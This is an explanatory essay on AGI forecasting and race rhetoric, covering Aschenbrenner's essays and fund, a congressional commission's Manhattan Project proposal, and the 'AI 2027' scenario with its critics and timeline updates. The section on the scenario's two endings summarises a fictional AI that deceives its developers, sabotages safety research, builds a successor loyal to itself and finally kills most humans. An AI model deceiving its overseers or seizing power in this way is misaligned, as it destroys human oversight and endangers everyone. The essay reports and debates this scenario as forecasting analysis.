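His forecast counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By his comparison, language models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected the trends behind this to continue:

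- Developers used about half an order of magnitude more computing power each year, or roughly 3.2 times as much.
- Algorithms improved by about the same amount, so that a given computer could do the work of one 3.2 times as powerful a year earlier.
- Developers also removed obstacles that kept models from using abilities they already had, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools. He called this "unhobbling".

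Together, the first two trends multiply to a factor of ten per year, or 10,000 over the four years after GPT-4. Adding unhobbling, Aschenbrenner expected another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school. This would produce AI that could do complex knowledge work, including AI research, at least as well as people. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make ten years of algorithmic progress (five orders of magnitude at the usual rate) in a year or less. He therefore expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by the end of the decade.

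Like the scaling hypothesis, this forecast assumes that more computing power will keep producing more general ability, but the next factor of 10,000 might add less than the last. Aschenbrenner also admitted that developers were running out of text to train on, and that scaling up existing methods would stop working when the text ran out. He expected the companies to get past this "data wall" with AI-generated training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In mid-2024 outsiders could do little to check how well the companies' versions of these methods worked, and Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to keep them more secret.

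### Public dates and secret methods

In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asked AI companies to protect their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights wouldn't have helped China much but that stealing AGI's would, and that adequate protection might take years to build. Algorithmic secrets are the technical ideas that make training work. He believed that companies were already developing the crucial ones, and he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months if security didn't improve.

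He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to a rival as 10 to 100 times more computing power. Thousands of people had access to them, and some talked at parties. But he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough, and he pointed out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour. He wanted researchers to eventually work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with data centers cut off from outside networks.

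Aschenbrenner wanted to keep secret how to build AGI, but not when he expected it or his general case for that date, which he was publishing himself. His reason for secrecy resembles Bostrom's worry that open science leaves too many competitors close to the front. He argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make sure a system was safe, but with a two-month lead it would have to keep going.

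Aschenbrenner's main historical example is graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard, after several angry arguments, persuaded him not to publish them. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made an incorrect measurement. With no published result to check it against, the Germans turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. Historians disagree about how much one measurement mattered to a program that had other problems, but it's a good example of secrecy preserving a rival's mistake. Secrecy can also preserve an ally's mistakes. If American companies hid their results from one another, a company with a faulty safety test might not find out that a competitor had already discovered the fault.

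### Why he thought the state had to know

Aschenbrenner predicted in the chapter *IV. The Project* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might run the project through contracts, as it does with Boeing, without owning the companies. He described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also in effect recommended the project by calling it the only sane option and saying that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better".

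He gave several reasons for government control. He didn't think a chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon ever built, or that a startup could keep Chinese intelligence out. He also expected competing companies to rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI was improving itself. He thought officials would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories, learn the subject and build a working organization, and they wouldn't have that time if they found out only at the end.

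Aschenbrenner had watched something similar in early 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows although Covid cases were growing exponentially. Within weeks the country had shut down. His other precedent was the slow start of the atomic bomb project. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. However, Aschenbrenner didn't want to copy all of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which had kept even the vice president from knowing about it. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials.

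But Chinese officials could also read *Situational Awareness* online. Aschenbrenner called it the "saving grace" of poor American security that the Chinese Communist Party probably wasn't yet convinced about AGI, and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts to steal it. In the chapter on China, he explained how the country could catch up once the party was convinced, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms. Hanania asked in the title of a review whether Aschenbrenner would awaken the Chinese giant.

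Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to notice anyway, once AI companies were worth trillions of dollars and building enormous data centers. That seems right, but it only shows that withholding his essays wouldn't have kept them ignorant for long. He thought two years' notice would be extremely valuable to Washington, and by the same reasoning it would have some value to Beijing. To justify publishing, he also had to argue that the United States would benefit more from it. There is a case for this, since American companies had most of the secrets and so had the most to gain from tightening security early. But he could have made that case to officials in private.

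### Readers and investors

The essays spread quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten takeaways on June 23 and called the essays a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. In September, Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media. Hu (2026), in a Chinese-language profile for Tencent News, reported that some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues at OpenAI said many of the ideas had already been circulating and that his talent was for turning them into a persuasive story.

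He was also raising money for an investment firm focused on AGI, and the Axios article already called him its founder. He named the firm Situational Awareness. Its backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. kiankyars (2026) found from the firm's regulatory filings that its main US fund first registered an offering on September 23, 2024, and made its first sale on November 1.

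| Date | Reported size of the fund |
|---|---|
| Start | about $225 million |
| August to October 2025 | $1.5 billion or more |
| May 2026 | over $20 billion |
| July 2026, at its peak | $45 billion in assets, by the highest report |
| July 30, 2026 | about $10 billion |
| November 2026 | over $10 billion, mostly in private companies |

The starting figure is from Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The highest figure is from Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, while Hu reports a peak of about $24 billion. Son's and Hu's figures may differ because some reports count assets the fund had bought with borrowed money.

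Aschenbrenner's fund invested a lot of borrowed money. On July 24, 2026, he told investors that the fund had returned 439 percent in the first half of the year and that falling prices were a rare opportunity to buy. Six days later, the fund was selling most of its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, to repay its lenders. Reuters reporters Sen and Saini saw a letter to investors that put July's loss at 67 percent. Stanciuc reports that the fund had roughly four dollars invested for every dollar of its own. At that ratio, ignoring options and bets on falling prices, a decline of about 17 percent in the investments would cause a loss that large.

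In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading, though such inquiries can end without action. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that by November Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing and held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

Neither the fund's gains nor its collapse is strong evidence for or against AGI in 2027, though people have treated the gains as proof of his foresight and the collapse as proof that he was wrong. The fund mostly invested in data-center operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers, which do well when spending on computing rises. Technology companies might spend more because AGI is near, or only because they believe it is. The fund lost its money because it had borrowed too heavily to withstand a month of falling prices, and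 prices can fall for a month whether or not AGI is close.

### The Commission's recommendation

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Commission's definition of AGI was confusing because it required a system to be as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, and also to outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much harder.

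The recommendation may not have come from Aschenbrenner's essays, although it followed them by five months and used the same analogy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of AI companies, presents the essays and the recommendation as parts of one story. But it also says that people in Silicon Valley had widely discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner took the idea to the mainstream. Even if this account is right, the commissioners could have heard the idea from someone else.

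Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained his reasoning to Axios (2025) the following February. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. He also mentioned that the government had carried out the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project through contracts with industry. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner, but this doesn't rule out influence, because the published interview was a condensed excerpt and people often forget where they first met an idea. A citation or a commissioner's recollection of reading the essays would be good evidence of influence. The order of events and the shared analogy are much weaker evidence, especially since the Manhattan Project is the first comparison most Americans would think of for a large secret weapons program.

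When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government have this capability, and that there were risks to confront along the way. Aschenbrenner had written a chapter on that danger, and wanted a lead over China partly so that the United States could slow down. The Commission recommended the race but not the slowdown. Campos had feared a response like this, although nobody has shown that these officials were responding to Aschenbrenner.

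### False stakes

Two months after the essays, Kannegieter (2024) published the most detailed early criticism, *AI Timelines and National Security*, on Lawfare, a website about national security law. He argued that if leaders believe superintelligence will decide their country's survival within a few years, they can rationalize almost anything. During the Cold War, American leaders feared that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow, and this fear helped lead them to fight in Vietnam and support coups in Latin America. If AGI is ten years further away, the government doesn't need to take desperate steps such as nationalizing companies or keeping out foreign researchers, and people working on safety have another decade.

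Kannegieter spends most of his article disputing the date. He said that language models couldn't reason, that GPT-4 rarely multiplied five-digit numbers correctly, and that the best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent. He complained that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination", the term for a model making things up, only once in 165 pages. Models still make things up, but they have overcome most of the other weaknesses he listed. Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about the speed of progress so far.

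Aschenbrenner also claimed that a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates the world, perhaps by making it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Progress in AI models hasn't tested this claim, which does more than the predicted date of AGI to make a race seem necessary. A government that expected AGI in 2027 but thought it would be safe for a rival to catch up a year later would have little reason to panic.

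The idea that talk of a race can create one is older than the essays. In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race from the dangers of an actual race. They argued that the description alone can make cooperation look naive and caution look like losing, and that it may start a race where none existed. For example, American officials might fund a crash program because they wrongly believe China has one. Chinese officials might then respond by starting their own, which would make the original claim true. The people who made that claim could then cite the Chinese program as evidence that they had been right.

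Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. He argued that the public evidence didn't show China racing for superintelligence, and that American insistence that it was might start such a race. In the formal race model's terms, such insistence raises enmity.

The United States and China were already competing over AI before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, and American prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI technology a few months before the essays came out. But competing to sell AI, or to use it in factories and armies, is different from racing to build a superintelligence before the other side does. The essays, and then the Commission, encouraged people to think of the rivalry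 as a race to superintelligence.

Another reply is that officials can't prepare for something nobody tells them about, and that telling them publicly lets outsiders check the argument, which they couldn't do with a confidential memo. Kannegieter could critique Aschenbrenner's argument in detail because it had been published. Two years later Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, could grade the predictions Aschenbrenner had put dates on, and found the ones about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. The US government had loosened some export controls and approved commercial deals, which isn't how Aschenbrenner expected a government to behave as it began to take AGI seriously.

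### Forecasting and investing at once

Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund that would benefit if people believed him. He could gain even from a wrong forecast if enough investors acted on it before it proved wrong. Once the fund was large, his admirers studied its quarterly filings for hints about what to buy, so even disclosing his holdings could push up their price.

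According to Hu, Aschenbrenner's supporters valued his willingness to bet on his own judgment, which Taylor had complained that MIRI's leaders wouldn't do. Aschenbrenner had something to lose, and Stanciuc writes that the collapse erased a fortune on paper. This is decent evidence that he was sincere. A bet against someone who disagreed that AGI would arrive by a given date would be better evidence about his timeline, because talking confidently in public couldn't have helped him win. A fund manager also invests other people's money, and has a reason to keep sounding confident when investors might withdraw it.

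None of this makes his arguments wrong, and readers can check the figures behind most of them. The conflict matters more for the parts they can't check, such as his confidence that the companies would get past the data wall.

### Was China racing to AGI?

Aschenbrenner wrote in his introduction that "the AGI race has begun", but in later chapters he described a Chinese government that hadn't entered it. He judged Chinese models comparable at best to those of second-tier American companies, and noted that one was almost a copy of Meta's Llama 2. American companies had bet far more on scaling. He predicted that China would make an enormous effort once it took AGI seriously.

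The official evidence available in 2024 mostly supported the view that China was not yet racing toward AGI. China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, then less than $150 billion. That is an ordinary industrial target, not one a government would set if it expected superintelligence. The plan was seven years old, though, and governments can change their minds privately. When the Commission's report came out, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States race. If the commissioners had good public evidence of a Chinese race, they would presumably have included it there. Kuiken's argument didn't depend on such evidence, because he was asking his colleagues to assume the worst.

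Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. American officials took it as a sign that they had underestimated China, and they had in fact underestimated its companies. DeepSeek had improved how models work, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind the best American ones. Aschenbrenner had expected a gap of years if American companies protected their methods. They never adopted most of the security he asked for, so the small gap isn't a fair test of his advice. But his advice has a limit, because a rival can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, without stealing any weights or algorithms. A company that sells access to its model can make this harder but can't entirely prevent it.

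There is less evidence of a race by the Chinese state. AI spending in China remained far below American spending, and the government discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help Huawei and other domestic manufacturers. A government that believed AGI was two years away would probably have taken every chip it could get, while one that expected a longer contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers. The policy is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint than against a long-term plan. In January 2026 an American jury convicted the former Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner had cited. The conviction supports his warning about espionage, but a country that only wanted a competitive AI industry would also steal chip designs.

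In its official statements in 2026, China took the dangers of very advanced AI more seriously, but that doesn't mean it had decided to race to build it. If China does start a crash program, it will be hard to say how much Aschenbrenner's essays contributed, because Chinese leaders had also seen ChatGPT, the American chip restrictions and DeepSeek's success, and after November 2024 they could read an official American proposal to get to AGI first.

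## 2025–2026: "AI 2027" and the charge that it fed the race

Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to win a race to superintelligence. On April 3, 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which the United States stays ahead. In the likelier of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had objected to Taylor's use of the word "scam".

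Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that he got many things wrong, but he anticipated models that reason in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He had left that story without an ending, and *AI 2027* was his attempt to supply one. The team began drafting in early 2024. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an end, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

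Lifland explained the motive in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Many people said AI might take over, but he thought hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with. It also feels more pressing to a general reader than an abstract argument, and much of the later criticism was about how that vividness affected readers.

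### AI that speeds up AI research

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can write code and uses it in its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. In early 2027, just before its AI takes over programming entirely, China steals the model's weights, which brings the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, to within a few months of OpenBrain. From then on each generation of AI does much of the research that produces the next, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

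The team estimated that human researchers would need around a hundred years to make the same progress. Steve Newman, one of the early critics, objected that a speed-up this large requires every part of the research to get faster, a point known in computing as Amdahl's law. If 95 percent of the work becomes 1,000 times faster and the other 5 percent doesn't change, a 100-day project takes 5 days for the unchanged part and about a tenth of a day for the rest, so it is only about 20 times faster.

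Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed an answer from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no step is left that only humans can do. The remaining bottleneck is computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt thought a superhuman researcher might get far more out of the same computers. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company already uses them ten times as effectively as the typical one. Nobody knows whether a researcher could be far more effective than the best human, and much of the story depends on it. Lifland's median estimate for the step from automated coding to superintelligence is now two years, and he gives roughly a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten.

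### Two endings

In the second half of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them and sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind.

In the race ending, they carry on, and the AI designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. Both governments fear falling behind, so they let their AIs build robot factories very quickly. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that looks like peace but mostly serves the AIs, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and the American AI does what its makers want, but the Chinese AI does not.

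The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote it first and then added the hopeful branch, partly because a single ending would have made them look more confident than they were, Lifland said. For a while they tried to write a version in which the world had much longer than two or three months to make the AI safe, but they couldn't think of international politics that would make it seem realistic. The good ending therefore relies on a fair amount of luck.

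Lifland and his coauthors didn't expect the details to come true. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the scenario, and he puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone at less than half. But "AI 2027" does claim to describe a likely course of events. It gives its aim as "predictive accuracy", and a footnote says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The footnote adds that the authors are emphatically not doing this and hope that what they depict does not happen.

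That answers a question about motive, but a prediction can help bring itself about whether or not its author wants it to, as Moore's law did in the chip industry.

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions eventually read it. Lifland had thought a response that large had about a one-in-ten chance. He gives much of the credit to Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, though Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast and most of the writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

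### "OpenBrain" as an investor pitch

In August 2025 a blogger called SE Gyges went through the scenario line by line and concluded that it was, in effect, a funding pitch for OpenAI, which was trying to raise $40 billion at the time. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so investors would get their money back only if its future products were vastly more valuable than its current ones. *AI 2027* describes such a future, with OpenBrain worth $8 trillion by October 2027. The scenario names OpenBrain more than a hundred times, hardly mentions its American competitors, and has it stay ahead of its only serious rival, which is Chinese.

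Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Gyges accused him of keeping the company's view of the world, including its faith in computing power and in a single winner, and of disagreeing with it only about how careful to be. Gyges didn't accuse him of secretly working for OpenAI.

This is hard to refute because it would fit almost any story in which AI becomes very powerful. A company that sells AI benefits whenever people believe AI will soon be worth trillions, so a forecaster who really believes it can't avoid writing something that suits the company. Gyges has better, more specific evidence from the slowdown ending. There, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, an outcome that a real company in OpenBrain's position would be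 very happy with.

The authors gave other reasons for depicting one dominant company. They wrote that they had invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. When the writer Max Harms complained that they should have described many close competitors, they replied that most industries have a leader, and that in a very fast takeoff, a lead of a few months becomes a big gap in ability. Kokotajlo disagreed with most of Gyges's critique but praised the blogger for reading the whole scenario carefully, and wished more critics would write scenarios of their own.

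Gyges also argued that the story makes the Chinese rival, DeepCent, more vivid than the danger from AI. DeepCent supplies most of the conflict, and Chinese AI ends up with the wrong goals in both endings, while American AI has a chance of being safe. A reader could reasonably conclude that safety and American victory are the same thing. Gyges blamed the thriller style for obscuring the lesson about safety with the contest with China. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had made a harsher version of the complaint that April in the podcast episode *AGI* (2025), where they called the scenario elaborate science fiction with "Sinophobia to boot".

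On this point Gyges is largely right about the text, whatever the authors intended. The slowdown works only because OpenBrain has a few months to spare, and Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for staying ahead of China. Another reader found the scenario oddly flattering to Donald Trump and JD Vance. This surprised Kokotajlo, who thought he had described a bumbling government easily outmaneuvered by company lobbyists, and he apologized that this hadn't come across.

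### What Vance said

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* was Vice President Vance. On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. Six days later, Douthat's podcast carried a conversation with Vance. AI was a small part of it, and the summary from RealClearReligion (2025) lists only deportations, tariffs and Vance's faith. But Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", which almost certainly means *AI 2027*.

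Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't.

Gyges considered this conclusive, because the scenario had reached the official most responsible for AI in the White House and he had come away worrying about China. A defender on LessWrong called that uncharitable, arguing that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so the surprise was that a vice president would discuss a pause without dismissing it.

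Neither reading has much support, because nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. His attitude to regulation and rivalry was clear before it came out. That February he attended an AI summit in Paris where scores of countries, including China, signed an international pledge on safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States did not (Fortune, 2025). So *AI 2027* probably didn't give him the idea of a race. It may have made him take loss of control more seriously, but Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause.

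Vance's answer also closely matches what "AI 2027" had predicted. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo explained why a president would keep saying yes to more AI. He said that if one country locked its superintelligence in a box while another used its own freely in its economy and army, the second would dominate the first within about a year. He added that this was a forecast and "not a recommendation", and that such a race would be quite bad for humanity. An official who absorbed the forecast but not the warning would sound like Vance, but if Kokotajlo was right about how officials think, so would one who had read neither.

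### Alarm as advertising

Gyges's charge is part of a broader criticism. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and then complains about the consequences. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* traces the word to 2021. In an early case, critics of social media who warned that Facebook could control people's minds were repeating what it told advertisers. Vice later applied the idea to AGI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes the same argument about OpenAI, whose chief executive had described the arrival of superintelligence as perhaps the most important and scary project in human history. The journalist Brian Merchant thought OpenAI wanted people to be afraid because it stood to gain if they believed its product could remake the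 world.

Bender, writing as Emily (2025), extended this to people outside the companies. Her *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* classed *AI 2027* among "hype artifacts" and compared them to bad fan fiction. The technology critic Paris Marx has argued that stories of an AI apocalypse exaggerate what the products can do and distract from more ordinary harms.

The argument is strongest when the person raising the alarm also sells the product. It is weaker against a former employee who gave up a job at the company, and it does not show whether the alarm is justified. One participant in a related forum debate argued that a person could accept that predictions of AGI mainly work as hype and still have no reason to change their mind about how close AGI is. That person would have good reason to look for evidence in research from across the field rather than rely on the companies.

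One useful sign that a forecast is a warning rather than a promotion is that the forecaster asks for something that would hurt the companies. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. A company seeking $40 billion would not want its investors to hope for that. Another sign is that forecasters announce news that weakens their own story. The team moved its dates later several times in 2025, when a promoter would have preferred to keep them close.

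These are signs of sincerity, but sincere people can still feed a race. Measuring the effect would require studying readers. For example, researchers could randomly assign congressional staff to read *AI 2027*, a version with no Chinese rival, or an unrelated article, then ask whether the government should restrict AGI projects or fund one. If the original raised support for funding and the version without the rival raised support for restrictions, Gyges would be right about the story's effect, and the authors could keep the warning and change the plot. One sentence from Vance, with no record of what he thought beforehand, can't show that effect.

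### A year in the title

Some people who share the authors' fears objected that the public may stop listening to anyone who warns about superintelligence if 2027 ends without it. This objection would hold even if publicity had no effect on the race. Yudkowsky wrote that he shook his head when he saw the title, because it would sacrifice credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, partly at the expense of other people who were trying to warn the public.

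Even the year a careful forecaster considers most likely usually has less than a 50 percent chance of being right. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that most people can keep a figure like 10 percent in mind, because they round it to "won't happen" or "will happen". A detailed story about one year therefore tends to leave them expecting that year.

This had already happened by January 2026, when several newspapers ran versions of a story that the Irish Examiner headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but it compared that guess with a new forecast that put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project, the later date came from Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default. Kokotajlo's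 median for that milestone was late 2029.

The team had tried to prevent this. *AI 2027* said in a front-page footnote that the team's medians were somewhat later than 2027, and Kokotajlo told Douthat in May 2025 that he was already guessing 2028. In November, before the headlines, the team added a paragraph to the front page explaining the difference between a mode and a median. It is fair to blame the newspapers for the comparison, but people remember titles and rarely read footnotes. Lifland now says that the title led readers to focus on dates more than the team had anticipated.

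Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. The team had chosen the title after an internal survey. Kokotajlo's top choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027", though its proposed web address also contained the year.

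Yudkowsky's policy is not to name years. He has long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and he thinks that someone who doesn't know should say so. He told Cotra that neither of them knew when transformative AI would come and that her premises were clearly false. He would say that her dates were too late only if she insisted on a direction.

This only partly protects him from a failed prediction. A commenter pointed out that he had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about the world ending by 2030, and had once suggested on social media that young children might not live to see kindergarten. He had also pushed back much harder against late dates than against early ones. Readers will infer a forecast from remarks like these, and it will be vaguer and harder to hold him to than one he wrote down.

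Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the main reply. He argued that people who believe AGI is very close should say so loudly, so that others can treat it as urgent and they themselves can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". *AI 2027* also invited bets, and two were confirmed by the end of April 2025. In one, a skeptic wagered $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. In the other, the researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story, risking $800 to win $100, terms that make sense only for someone at least 89 percent sure of winning.

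Keeping a warning vague avoids a public failure but also prevents anyone from learning from it. Whether giving dates was worth the lost trust depends partly on how people react at the end of 2027. One reader thought the title would hardly matter. If AI is obviously transforming the world by then, few people will mind that the date was slightly off, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

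### An error that outsiders found

The team published its timelines model with the story, and critics soon found a problem in the model. One version extended a trend in time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It allowed each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. Peter Johnson, a commenter, noticed that the forecast then hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start, and joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

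Suppose that the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before (the numbers are invented). The first *n* doublings then take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so even infinitely many would fit into 50 months. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, which takes 34 months. An AI that can do only one-second tasks needs 23 doublings, which take 46 months. It starts with tasks 3,600 times shorter but arrives only about a year later. If every doubling took 5 months, it would arrive five years later.

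The authors replied that they had never meant the formula for arbitrary starting points and had relied more on a second method, but agreed that they should have made the formula's influence clearer. A blogger called titotal then published a long critique, and the team conceded some of its points, including that a graph they had circulated didn't represent their model properly. By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of these corrections. Johnson and titotal could find the mistakes only because the team had published its reasoning, which didn't tell developers how to build anything.

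### The scorecard

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By mid-2025, AI had scored 74.5 percent on a standard set of software-repair tasks, against a forecast of 85 percent. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation around October, rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

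"AI 2027" puts 21 months between its publication and the start of the takeoff in January 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this period would last 32 months, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they combined the numbers. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, or 84 percent with a median, but they reported a less flattering figure. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 percent, and in August they put it between 70 and 90 percent.

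Their forecasts also changed. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070. It moved to 2030 by late 2020, after GPT-3, and to 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later through 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The next table shows the group's medians for an Automated Coder, its term for AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

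| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change, chiefly that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

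In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and guessed that it would be about 20 times with an Automated Coder. The amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The group's full model, in which AI also speeds up its own improvement, gave an earlier date.

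Within eight months of the headlines about a delay, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was back in 2027, although "AI 2027" has it happening early that year. The August figures assume that governments do nothing to slow AI down. Some of the earlier ones didn't, so part of the shift may come from this change in assumptions. The authors also disagree widely. Kokotajlo gives a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90 percent until October 2070.

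### Who was too slow

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published an article giving AGI a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he scored his own and others' forecasts for the previous year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have served well as predictions for the next six to eighteen months.

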